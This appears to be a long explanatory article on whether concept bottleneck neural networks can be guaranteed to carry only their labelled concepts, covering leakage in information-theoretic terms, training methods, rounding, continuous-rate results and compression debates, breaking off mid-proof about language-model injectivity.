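# Can a neural network bottleneck be guaranteed to transmit only its labelled content?

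## What would it mean for a bottleneck to transmit only its labels?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a set of attributes people have named in advance, called concepts, and then predicts its answer from those estimates alone. This design is meant to let a person read the middle layer, see what an answer is based on, and correct it. However, the layer often carries information about the input beyond what its labels name, which researchers call leakage. Information theory lets researchers measure leakage in bits and ask whether it can be guaranteed to be zero.

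### From photograph to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to turn an ordinary network into a model of this kind. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss term that trains each unit to match its own concept.

In a network that identifies bird species, the input X is the pixels of a photograph. The labels C are annotators' records of whether the bird has a striped wing, a hooked beak and so on. A narrow layer passes on one value per attribute, and these values form the bottleneck Z. The last part of the network predicts the species, which is the task Y, from Z alone. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph. The annotations were noisy (crowdworkers disagreed over whether a belly was red or rufous, for example), so the researchers gave every photograph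 of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

The value for "striped wing" can be soft or hard. A soft value is a real number, either a probability such as 0.93 or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. A hard value is 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes another option, sampling several yes-or-no vectors from the soft probabilities and averaging the resulting predictions.

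A user who sees that the network has misread the wing can make an intervention, overwriting that one value and letting the rest of the network recompute the species. In a second application, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Interventions on logits are awkward because no particular logit means "yes". For the birds, the researchers used the 95th percentile of the logit's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Interventions also assume that the value represents little besides the wing. If it also carries information about the legs, overwriting it changes that information too.

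Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves. In independent training, the first half learns to predict the labels from photographs and the second half learns to predict species from the true labels, so that the halves first meet at test time. In sequential training, the first half learns in the same way, and the second half then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising

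task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential one.

On the birds, independent training gave a species error of 24.0%, sequential training 24.3% and joint training 19.9%, against 17.5% for a network of the same shape with no concept loss. Joint training thus cut species error by about four points, while the average concept error barely changed (3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%, in the same order). *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual summary that joint training is often the most accurate, independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, and sequential training is a compromise. None of the three losses penalizes the layer for carrying information beyond its labels, and *Do Concept Bottleneck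 Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that a jointly trained model with a single concept predicted the target far better than a predictor given that concept's true value.

### Information in bits

The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. If half of all birds have striped wings, the wing label has an entropy of 1 bit. Rarer attributes have less. In the bird data an attribute is present about one time in ten on average, and a label with exactly that frequency has an entropy of

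−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

All birds of a species share the same labels, so the species determines all 112 attributes. Their joint entropy therefore cannot exceed log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, whereas it would be about 53 bits if the attributes were independent and equally rare.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) defines it as I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. The measure is symmetric and never negative. Suppose half of the birds have striped wings and a detector is right 90% of the time for both striped and unstriped wings. Its reading reduces the uncertainty about the wing from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the wing.

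Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. Conditioning on C can lower or raise the mutual information. For someone who knows the true label, a detector's reading gives no further information about the wing. Two independent fair coin flips have 0 bits of mutual information, but this rises to 1 bit once we know whether they match, because either result then determines the other.

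The data-processing inequality means that no computation can create information. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives it for a final output that depends on the input only through a representation Z. Such an output has at most as much information about the input as Z has. Suppose the soft score for "striped wing" takes the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, and the same photograph always gets the same score. The score then carries 2 bits about the photograph. Rounding it to 0 or 1 leaves 1 bit, and later layers that receive only the rounded score cannot recover the other bit.

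The remaining definitions use a small artificial example. It has sixteen equally likely photographs, one for each combination of four yes-or-no features: striped wing, hooked beak, yellow legs, and water in the background. A photograph therefore has 4 bits of entropy. The annotators labelled only the wing and the beak, so its labels have 2 bits. The species depends on the wing, beak and legs. The concept set is incomplete because the legs have no label, and the gap is I(Y;X|C) = 1 bit.

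A bottleneck is sufficient for the labels if it keeps all the information the photograph contains about them, so that I(Z;C) = I(X;C). It is minimal if it has the smallest rate, I(X;Z), of all sufficient bottlenecks. Achille and Soatto define both terms for a task, and here the labels take the place of the task. In the artificial world, a layer that copies all four features is sufficient because it keeps both label bits, but its rate of 4 bits is not minimal. A layer that passes on only the wing and beak is both sufficient and minimal. A layer that passes on only the wing is not sufficient because it keeps just 1 of the 2 label bits.

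### Leakage and when it is zero

Leakage is I(X;Z|C), the number of bits that the bottleneck Z adds about the photograph X for someone who already knows all of its labels C. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science prove that this kind of quantity, a conditional mutual information, is zero exactly when X and Z are independent given C. It is an average over the possible label values c. Each term measures how far the joint distribution of X and Z, given c, is from the distribution they would have if they were independent given c. No term is negative, and a term is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

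The network computes Z from the photograph, possibly with added noise, and this gives the condition a concrete form:

p(z|x) = p(z|c).

For a bottleneck to transmit only its labels, any two photographs with the same labels must produce the same distribution of bottleneck values, so that Z depends on the input only through the labels. In a layer without noise, the values themselves must be identical. If two birds with the same labels yield 0.93 and 0.91 for "striped wing", the layer leaks information beyond the labels. Even a gap this small matters, because mutual information depends on whether values differ, not on how far apart they are.

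A useless layer can easily have zero leakage, for instance by outputting the same constant for every photograph. Users want both zero leakage and sufficiency. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) studies the corresponding pair of conditions for a task and points out that there may be no representation that satisfies both when the input does not fully determine the target.

Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts only task leakage, the surplus that helps to predict the task, I(Y;Z|C), where C is the hard concept values. Task leakage can never exceed I(X;Z|C), because Z depends on the species only through the photograph. It can be smaller. If a layer passes on wing, beak and background, I(X;Z|C) is 1 bit, but task leakage is zero because the extra bit contains nothing about the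 species. A bound on I(X;Z|C) is harder to obtain, but it covers every task, including any later trained on the same layer.

The choice of definition also explains why two papers appear to disagree about whether hard concepts leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write that a hard model has no leakage by definition, because its concepts are trained separately from the task and rounding removes any remaining leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the data than one might expect, and concluded that leakage may always be an issue whatever the form of the concepts. If leakage is measured as I(X;Z|C), rounding limits it, but a hard value still leaks whenever its mistakes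 depend on the photograph. For example, if a detector recognises striped wings over land but misses them over water, anyone who knows the wings are striped can infer the background from its output.

### One coordinate or the whole layer

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim for I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0 for each coordinate separately, where Z_j is the value for concept j and C_j is that concept's label. This differs from requiring zero leakage from the whole layer given all the labels, and in general neither condition implies the other.

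Suppose the "striped wing" value also encodes the beak. That coordinate leaks 1 bit because the beak cannot be inferred from the wing label, but the layer as a whole leaks nothing because the beak has its own label. An intervention on the wing will still disturb the beak. Parisini and colleagues call this kind of mixing interconcept leakage. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proves that a minimal coordinate leaks no information about the other labelled factors or the unlabelled ones.

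Less obviously, a layer can leak even when each of its coordinates is clean. Suppose the network tosses a fair coin for each photograph. The first coordinate transmits the wing label, flipped if the coin lands heads. The second transmits the beak label, flipped if the coin lands heads, with the result flipped if there is water in the background. Each coordinate alone is a fair coin toss, independent of the photograph, so each has zero leakage. But someone who has both values and knows both labels can cancel out the coin toss and work out whether there is water in the background, so the layer leaks 1 bit.

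The trick needs noise that the coordinates share. With independent noise, or none, the layer's leakage is at most the sum of the coordinate leakages. For a given photograph, independent noise makes the entropy of the layer equal to the sum of the coordinates' entropies. Over photographs with the same labels, the entropy of the layer is at most that sum. The layer's leakage is the second entropy minus the first, so it is at most the sum of the same difference for each coordinate. Each difference is at most that coordinate's leakage, because knowing all the labels instead of just one can only lower it. Almudévar and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate, so the bound applies to their model, but it may be loose. If each of 112 coordinates leaks up to 0.1 bits, the bound for the layer is 11.2 bits, which is more than the bird labels can carry.

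### Rate equals labelled rate plus leakage

The chain rule for mutual information splits what Z reveals about two variables into what it reveals about one of them and what it adds about the other. The split works in either order:

I(X,C;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(X;Z|C)

I(X,C;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(C;Z|X)

Since the network computes Z from the photograph, the labels add nothing about Z for someone who has the photograph, and the last term is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

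I(X;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(X;Z|C).

The rate is the labelled rate plus the leakage. Fischer derives the same identity with the task in place of the labels. The identity holds when the network runs on its own, but an intervention can break it, because the user may supply a label that the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a wing hidden behind a branch.

In the artificial world of sixteen photographs the accounts look like this, in bits:

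| The layer passes on | Rate I(X;Z) | Labelled rate I(Z;C) | Leakage I(X;Z\|C) | Task leakage I(Y;Z\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wing, beak | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| wing, beak, background | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| wing, beak, legs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| all four features | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The identity also gives a figure for the real birds. A layer of unrounded real numbers will generally give each of the 11,788 photographs its own vector. If these photographs are the only possible inputs and are equally likely, the layer's rate is then log₂ 11,788, or about 13.5 bits. The labels account for at most 7.6 of these bits, so at least 5.9 are leakage, which is enough to pick out one photograph among the 59 or so of its species. The calculation doesn't depend on how well the model predicts its concepts.

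A cap on the rate also caps the leakage, which can be at most the cap minus the labelled rate. Channel capacity, the most a channel can carry whatever the encoder does, therefore matters for a guarantee. Rounding alone gives a weak cap. A hard layer of 112 yes-or-no values can carry up to 112 bits. The labels account for 7.6 of those, so more than 104 bits could still be leakage.

### Zero, at most so much, or none found

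Saying that a model "does not leak" can mean that leakage is exactly zero. This claim covers every possible photograph. It has to be proved from how the layer works, because a finite test can't rule out two untested photographs that share their labels but produce different values.

Transmitting only the labels can also mean that leakage is at most a stated number of bits. This claim also needs a proof, but it allows for small imperfections. Because leakage is an average, a low limit doesn't rule out a large leak on a single input. A layer with a leakage of 0.02 bits could reveal almost nothing on 999 photographs and ten bits on the thousandth.

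It can also mean that someone tested for leakage and found none, in which case the claim depends on the test they used. Parisini and colleagues score a model by how much more information its concept values carry about the task, and about one another, than the true labels do. If the "striped wing" value in the artificial world also encodes the background, both scores are zero, although the layer leaks 1 bit. The score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) likewise compares how well learned and true concepts predict the task, so it is zero whenever the learned concepts predict the task no better than the true ones.

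All of these claims appear in the work of Almudévar and colleagues. A summary table marks each coordinate of their model as encoding only its own concept, which is the claim of exactly zero leakage. Their derivation supports only an upper bound on each coordinate's leakage. With the noise level they use, the bound in bits is 0.72 times the mean squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target for the label. The targets for a yes-or-no concept are +3 and −3, so a typical miss of 0.5 would cap that coordinate's leakage at 0.18 bits. The bound is guaranteed only if the mean is taken over all the photographs the model will process, and a mean over a sample only estimates it.

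The paper's experiments estimate what share of the uncertainty about unlabelled features the layer removes beyond what the labels remove. At the strictest setting, this was 0.0% on two sets of synthetic images and 17.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small natural photographs, where an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 18.5%. The paper acknowledges that removing all of this extra information remains difficult on highly varied data. "Encodes only its own concept" is therefore best read as describing the training's aim.

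*GlanceNets* (2022) uses the word "leak-proof" in its subtitle, based on experiments with handwritten digits and simple drawn shapes that found no leak. Such results can mislead, as is clearest with energy-based concept bottleneck models, which score how compatible combinations of concepts and answers are. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the two scores of Parisini and colleagues to one of these models and obtained 0.0017 and 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The scores were near zero because the model predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues tested the same architecture on one of their synthetic datasets and found that its bottleneck layer removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about unlabelled features relevant to the task, slightly more than the 45.5% for a network with no concept training.

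## Why does training on labels let other information through?

A concept bottleneck model learns its labels by minimising a concept loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one photograph and one yes-or-no concept, this loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Its average over photographs cannot fall below H(C|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the bottleneck's output is known. Training therefore pushes H(C|Z) down and the labelled rate, I(Z;C), up. The loss has no term for leakage, I(X;Z|C), so minimising it encourages the bottleneck to be sufficient but not minimal.

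Suppose a network gives striped wings a logit of 9 when there is water in the background and 8 when there is not, and each case occurs half of the time. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.9997, and the losses are about 0.0002 and 0.0005 bits. The coordinate now leaks one bit by revealing whether there is water in the background, but the average concept loss is only 0.00015 bits higher than if every striped wing had a logit of 9. Values between 8 and 9 also add very little loss, so the coordinate could in principle have a different value for every photograph and still predict the wing almost perfectly.

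Cross-entropy is lowest when each predicted probability equals the true chance of the label given the photograph. If the photograph determines the label, that chance is exactly 0 or 1, so a perfectly trained probability would carry no information beyond the label. But a network can output exactly 1 only with an infinite logit, so real training ends with finite logits that differ from photograph to photograph, and those differences can carry other information.

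Some designs lack even weak pressure to exclude other information. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector and computes a score from it. The concept loss applies only to the score, but the rest of the network receives the vector. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) tested such a model on a dataset of bird species and found that its predictions could not be reconstructed from the scores alone. The missing information about the species was in the vectors. Almudévar and colleagues note that a component's ability to predict a concept does not guarantee that it encodes only that concept.

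### One concept in place of ten

Early evidence came from the knee x-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For comparison, it gave a predictor that concept's true value. If the bottleneck carried only its label, the model should do about as well as this predictor. The table shows the typical error in the arthritis grade, with the single-concept results averaged over all ten.

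| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Removing nine concepts barely harmed the joint model, because the one remaining number could carry information about the grade itself. The paper describes the sequential and independent models as similar to the predictor given true values. However, the sequential model had a lower error than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth, as a small amount of leakage would produce.

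The same researchers used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the concept predictions. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they did not highlight the leg. This happened whether the concept predictor was trained jointly with the task predictor or independently of it, so the task loss can't be the only cause. A model can therefore predict a concept accurately without relying on the feature that the concept names.

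Saliency maps are imperfect, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing ones may suit these models poorly. Saralajew and colleagues used a more direct test, covering part of the bird. In a concept embedding model, the scores for a part barely changed when that part was covered.

Part of the reason is that all photographs of a bird species share the same labels, so a network that recognises the species can get all 112 right without looking at the wing. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the annotators' original records for each photograph and found that the two sets agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82%. The models of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%, so they must have relied partly on other cues to the species.

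To find these cues, Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network so that each feature depended on a small patch of the image. A separate classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% they obtained from the annotators' records for each photograph. Even the restricted network used the bird's head in place of its body, wings and tail.

Whether these cues count as leakage depends on which labels are used as C. If C is the set of labels shared by a whole species, those labels already identify the species, so revealing it adds no information. The same bottleneck does leak if C is the set of labels recorded for each photograph, because it then reveals more about the species than those labels do.

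### Telling odd from even without useful labels

Mahinpei and colleagues devised a test in which the labels carry no information. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no fours or fives. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so both labels were "no" for every image. They trained one network to predict these labels, then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the first network's two predicted probabilities.

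The true labels would allow an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The second network reached 69%. Since the labels never vary, the labelled rate is zero and everything the bottleneck carries is leakage. The accuracy also sets a minimum on the amount. To answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 69% of the time, a predictor needs at least

1 + 0.69 log₂ 0.69 + 0.31 log₂ 0.31 ≈ 0.11 bits.

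This information gets through because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". Two images that are both far from the boundary can still lie at different distances from it, and those distances reflect other properties of the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the "four" score and an image's position along the main direction of variation among the images. That position was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

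Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example of the same mechanism in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Points fall in four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is whether a point lies above zero. The task label alternates from cluster to cluster, so the concept is useless for predicting it. A soft concept score rises with height and so distinguishes all four clusters, and it gave a task accuracy of 86%. Rounding the score to "above" or "below" reduced accuracy to 50%. In a version of the digit task without threes and fours, the soft scores gave 67% and the rounded ones 51%.

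How much other information gets through can depend on incidental design choices. In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts and 95.9% with predicted ones. When they changed only the function that produces the concept values, limiting them to between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. High task accuracy therefore does not show that the concepts matter to the task.

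Concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, did not stop the leak because uncorrelated representations can still share information. Later methods penalise the surplus information directly.

### When the network can use the surplus

The three training methods differ in whether the task loss can change the encoder (the first half of the network) and whether the task head (the second half) can learn to use what the encoder leaks.

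In joint training, the encoder can learn to put extra information in the concept scores, and the head can learn to use it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both features, so the true labels don't distinguish them. But the encoder can give cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse, and the head can learn to compare the two scores.

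Training would find such a code because it can lower the joint loss, which is the task loss plus the concept loss weighted by λ. Suppose the encoder scores both concepts at 0.9 for every animal, and lowers one of them to 0.8 to mark the species. The concept loss rises by log₂(0.9/0.8), or 0.17 bits per animal. If cats and dogs are equally common, the task loss can fall by up to 1 bit, so the joint loss can fall for any λ below about 5.9. Margeloiu and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds, so the rise in concept loss from leaking could add almost nothing to the joint loss.

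In sequential training, the task loss never reaches the encoder, so it does not push the encoder towards such a code. But the head learns from the encoder's actual outputs and can use any surplus information they contain. The experiment with missing fours and fives used sequential training.

In independent training, the head is not trained on the encoder's outputs, so it cannot learn that 0.93 tends to go with one species and 0.91 with another. But the encoder is the same as in sequential training, and so is the leakage I(X;Z|C). With the fours and fives removed, an independently trained head would be trained only on "no, no" and would learn nothing about odd and even. The 0.11 bits would still be in the layer, and a new head could be trained to use them.

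Those bits may still affect the output. If the independent model passes on soft scores when it runs, its head receives values such as 0.93 that it never received in training, and small differences between them can change its answer. Independent training doesn't reward leakage or let the head learn a code, but the surplus information remains.

On the birds, Havasi and colleagues found that an independently trained soft model got all 112 concepts right for 48.1% of photographs and the species right for 72.8%. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got the species right for 82.1% but all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%, so its species predictions did not depend on getting them all right.

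Interventions expose this dependence, because overwriting a soft score with 0 or 1 erases whatever else it carried. In the same experiments, the accuracy of soft joint and sequential models fell as the researchers corrected more concepts, while the accuracy of soft independent and hard models rose. Informal experiments on the bird photographs, using labels that varied between photographs of the same species, showed a similar ordering. Before any corrections, accuracy was about 70% for joint models and 40% for sequential ones. With every concept set to its labelled value, it was about 15% for joint models, 30% for sequential ones and 50% for independent ones.

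### What the surplus makes up for

Soft concepts often give better task accuracy than hard ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which can make up for labels that leave out something the task needs or for an encoder that cannot express how the concepts are related.

Mahinpei and colleagues use an artificial task to show the effect of missing labels. Each example has three hidden numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two numbers can be right at most 75% of the time, because the two signs differ half the time and the answer then depends on the third. But a joint model with two coordinates, trained on those two signs, exceeded 90% accuracy for small enough λ. Both coordinates carried information about the missing third sign.

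The researchers then added an unlabelled coordinate, hoping it would carry the missing sign. It did not do so consistently, and the two labelled coordinates continued to leak. In joint training, the loss does not require the missing information to stay in the unlabelled coordinate.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that as soft models were trained with fewer and fewer bird concepts, independent models lost more accuracy than joint ones. This result is part of the paper's case for tolerating some leakage.

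The other weakness can arise even when the labels are complete. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, but the photograph is too blurred to tell which, so the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling hard values from these probabilities produces "fur and scales" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter, although both combinations are impossible. A head that receives the soft scores can learn that 0.5 and 0.5 mean "one or the other".

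Havasi and colleagues addressed this by predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. On the bird dataset, the share of photographs with every hard concept predicted correctly rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best soft joint model. Most of the hard model's disadvantage on this dataset therefore came from its encoder rather than from the use of hard concepts.

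This case also shows a limit of task leakage as a measure. If the labels are complete, I(Y;X|C) = 0, so task leakage, I(Y;Z|C), must also be zero. The surplus can still help the network, because the head has only predicted concepts and can use the surplus to compensate for their errors. Task leakage excludes this surplus because it is calculated as if the true labels were known, but the broader measure I(X;Z|C) includes it.

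### Why surplus gathers in rare concepts

The surplus varies across the bird concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports that in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a few concepts carry a large share of the information about the species. The informal bird experiments suggest that these are concepts with low entropy, such as attributes that few birds have. On such concepts, the predictions of joint models tended to differ more from those of a sequential model, whose encoder the task loss had not affected. This is somewhat surprising, since rare attributes are usually easier to predict.

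A likely reason is that these concepts leave more of their coordinate unused. A label that applies to half of all birds needs 1 bit, one that applies to a tenth needs 0.47 bits, and one that applies to a fiftieth needs 0.14 bits. If each coordinate can take four distinguishable values, it can carry up to 2 bits. That leaves room for 1 bit of other information with the most common label, 1.53 bits with the rarer one and 1.86 bits with the rarest.

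However, this can be only part of the explanation. Two yes-or-no concepts never differ by more than 1 bit in unused capacity, and a coordinate with many distinguishable values has plenty of spare capacity whatever its label. The strength of the relationship also varied considerably between models. Finally, the experiments measured how far the predictions moved, not the number of bits, so they only indirectly indicate where the surplus information is.

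### What rounding fixes

Rounding removes the small differences between soft scores, so the head can no longer use the difference between 0.93 and 0.91. In the digit task of Lockhart and colleagues, rounding brought accuracy back to chance. Errors in hard concepts can still leak information, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage with binary concepts as weaker but still present.

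Rounding also cannot limit the information in the labels themselves. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each made by splitting the space of digit images in two at random and labelling the two sides. They used these concepts to classify digits as odd or even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
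| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft values always did better, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. But a hundred hard values also revealed a good deal about the digits. If those values match their labels exactly, then I(X;Z|C) = 0 and none of this information is leakage. Together, the labels carry more information than you might expect from looking at each one alone. Likewise, Saralajew and colleagues point out that a vector of hard concepts can still identify a bird's species.

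Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a task in which uncertainty was the useful signal, because the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two answers. With rounded concepts, accuracy was 52%. It rose to 95% when the researchers ran the encoder many times with some of its units randomly switched off, rounded each prediction and averaged the results.

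They present this averaging as a way to keep the uncertainty without the leak, and accuracy on their digit task stayed at chance. Under the definition I(X;Z|C), though, the uncertainty itself counts as leakage. The true concept gives almost no information about the answer in their task, so if the two answers are equally common, 95% accuracy requires about 0.7 bits that the label does not supply.

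## How much can a continuous bottleneck carry?

Rounding limits each concept value to one bit. Without rounding or added noise, a value has no such limit, so even a layer with few values can carry any number of bits.

### A photograph in the digits of one number

A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, as a string of 1,204,224 bits. Writing that string after a binary point gives a single number between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the exact number can recover the photograph from its binary digits.

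A concept value could hide such a number. Any logit between 8 and 9 gives a striped wing a probability of almost 1, so a network could add the number to 8 if the bird has a striped wing and subtract it from −8 if not. The logit would then encode every pixel as well as its label.

One value can hold several numbers in the same way. For ten numbers between 0 and 1, its digits would be the first decimal digit of each, then the second decimal digit of each, and so on. With unlimited precision, a layer of one value can therefore carry as much as a layer of ten.

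Training is unlikely to find a code like this, because the rest of the network would have to respond to the millionth digit of a number. But a guarantee has to cover every code the layer allows, and even ordinary networks have unlimited rates in theory.

### Infinite or constant

Suppose a layer copies its input, a random number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Rounding the copy to 10 binary digits leaves 10 bits of information about the input, and rounding it to 1,000 digits leaves 1,000. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the limit of such figures as the rounding becomes finer, and in this example the limit is infinite.

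*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same result from the formula I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X). Entropy for continuous variables can be negative, and it is minus infinity for a value known exactly. In a deterministic (noise-free) network, the input fixes Z exactly, so H(Z|X) is minus infinity and I(X;Z) is generally infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove this for a broad class of networks. Their theorem has two main conditions:

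- At least part of the input's distribution is continuous, with a density that is itself continuous on some bounded region.
- Each unit's activation function, which turns its weighted input into its output, either has a slope that is continuous and always positive or changes distances by no more than a fixed factor in either direction.

The sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU functions all qualify. With such functions, I(X;Z) is infinite at every layer, however narrow, for almost every choice of weights. Step functions and the ordinary ReLU are exceptions. The ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so it can merge many inputs into one.

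An infinite rate also makes the leakage infinite, because the labels can account for only a finite number of bits.

Real photographs are discrete, since each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. The rate is therefore finite, but it is no more informative. If the network maps different inputs to different values, I(X;Z) equals the input entropy H(X) whatever the weights are, so an untrained network that does this has the same rate as a trained one that does. The 13.5 bits reported for the 11,788 bird photographs is this entropy.

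Amjad and Geiger point out that this makes the rate hard to reduce by training. The rate changes only when two inputs that had different values come to share one, or when two that shared a value separate. Small adjustments to the weights almost never do this, so the gradient used to adjust them is zero almost everywhere. Mutual information also doesn't measure how easy a code is to read. In one of their examples, two networks have the same rate and both keep the classes fully separate, but a single threshold is enough to read the class from only one network's output.

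### What the compression experiments measured

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks compress their inputs as they train. If so, ordinary training might remove some leakage. Their network had tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and its inputs were 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 bits. They sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins so that the measured information would be finite and could change during training. The measured information about the input rose at first and then fell for most of the training. They suggested that this compression was why deep networks do well on new data.

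Saxe and colleagues reproduced the fall, but it disappeared when they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, although the network still did well on new data. This happens because a single tanh unit's outputs move towards −1 and 1 as its weight grows. Eventually nearly all of them are in the two end bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's positive outputs keep spreading out instead. When the researchers made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, the fall also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network.

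The bins were a tool for analysis, and the network itself passed on unrounded values. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and the curves settled at 12 bits, the full entropy of the inputs. The true information had been constant all along. The earlier curves had tracked clustering. Inputs of the same class were moving closer together, so more of them fell into the same bin.

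Researchers still disagree about when networks compress in this looser sense. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found compression in networks without saturating units like tanh, but the amount varied greatly with the random starting weights. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a different measure, based on what inputs reveal only jointly, and finds clear compression phases with it. Regardless of these results, the information carried by a deterministic tanh network on a finite dataset stays constant.

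Saxe and colleagues gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. During training, the network's estimated information about the irrelevant inputs fell, even though its total information about the input rose. But the estimate assumed noise that the network did not have. The fall therefore shows only that differences due to the irrelevant inputs became small compared with that noise. The network's exact activations could still have revealed those inputs.

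### Different texts, different states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state for each one. In the usual design, a decoder-only transformer, each state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, and the model predicts the next token from the last state. Many of the model's components individually discard information, so one might expect different texts to end up with the same state.

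Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost surely does not happen. (A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.) Their proof begins with two different texts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

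Here r(s;θ) is the last hidden state for text s. The two texts collide when h(θ) = 0. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Each component of the model is real-analytic, which means that around any point a power series gives its exact value. Combinations of such functions are also real-analytic, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
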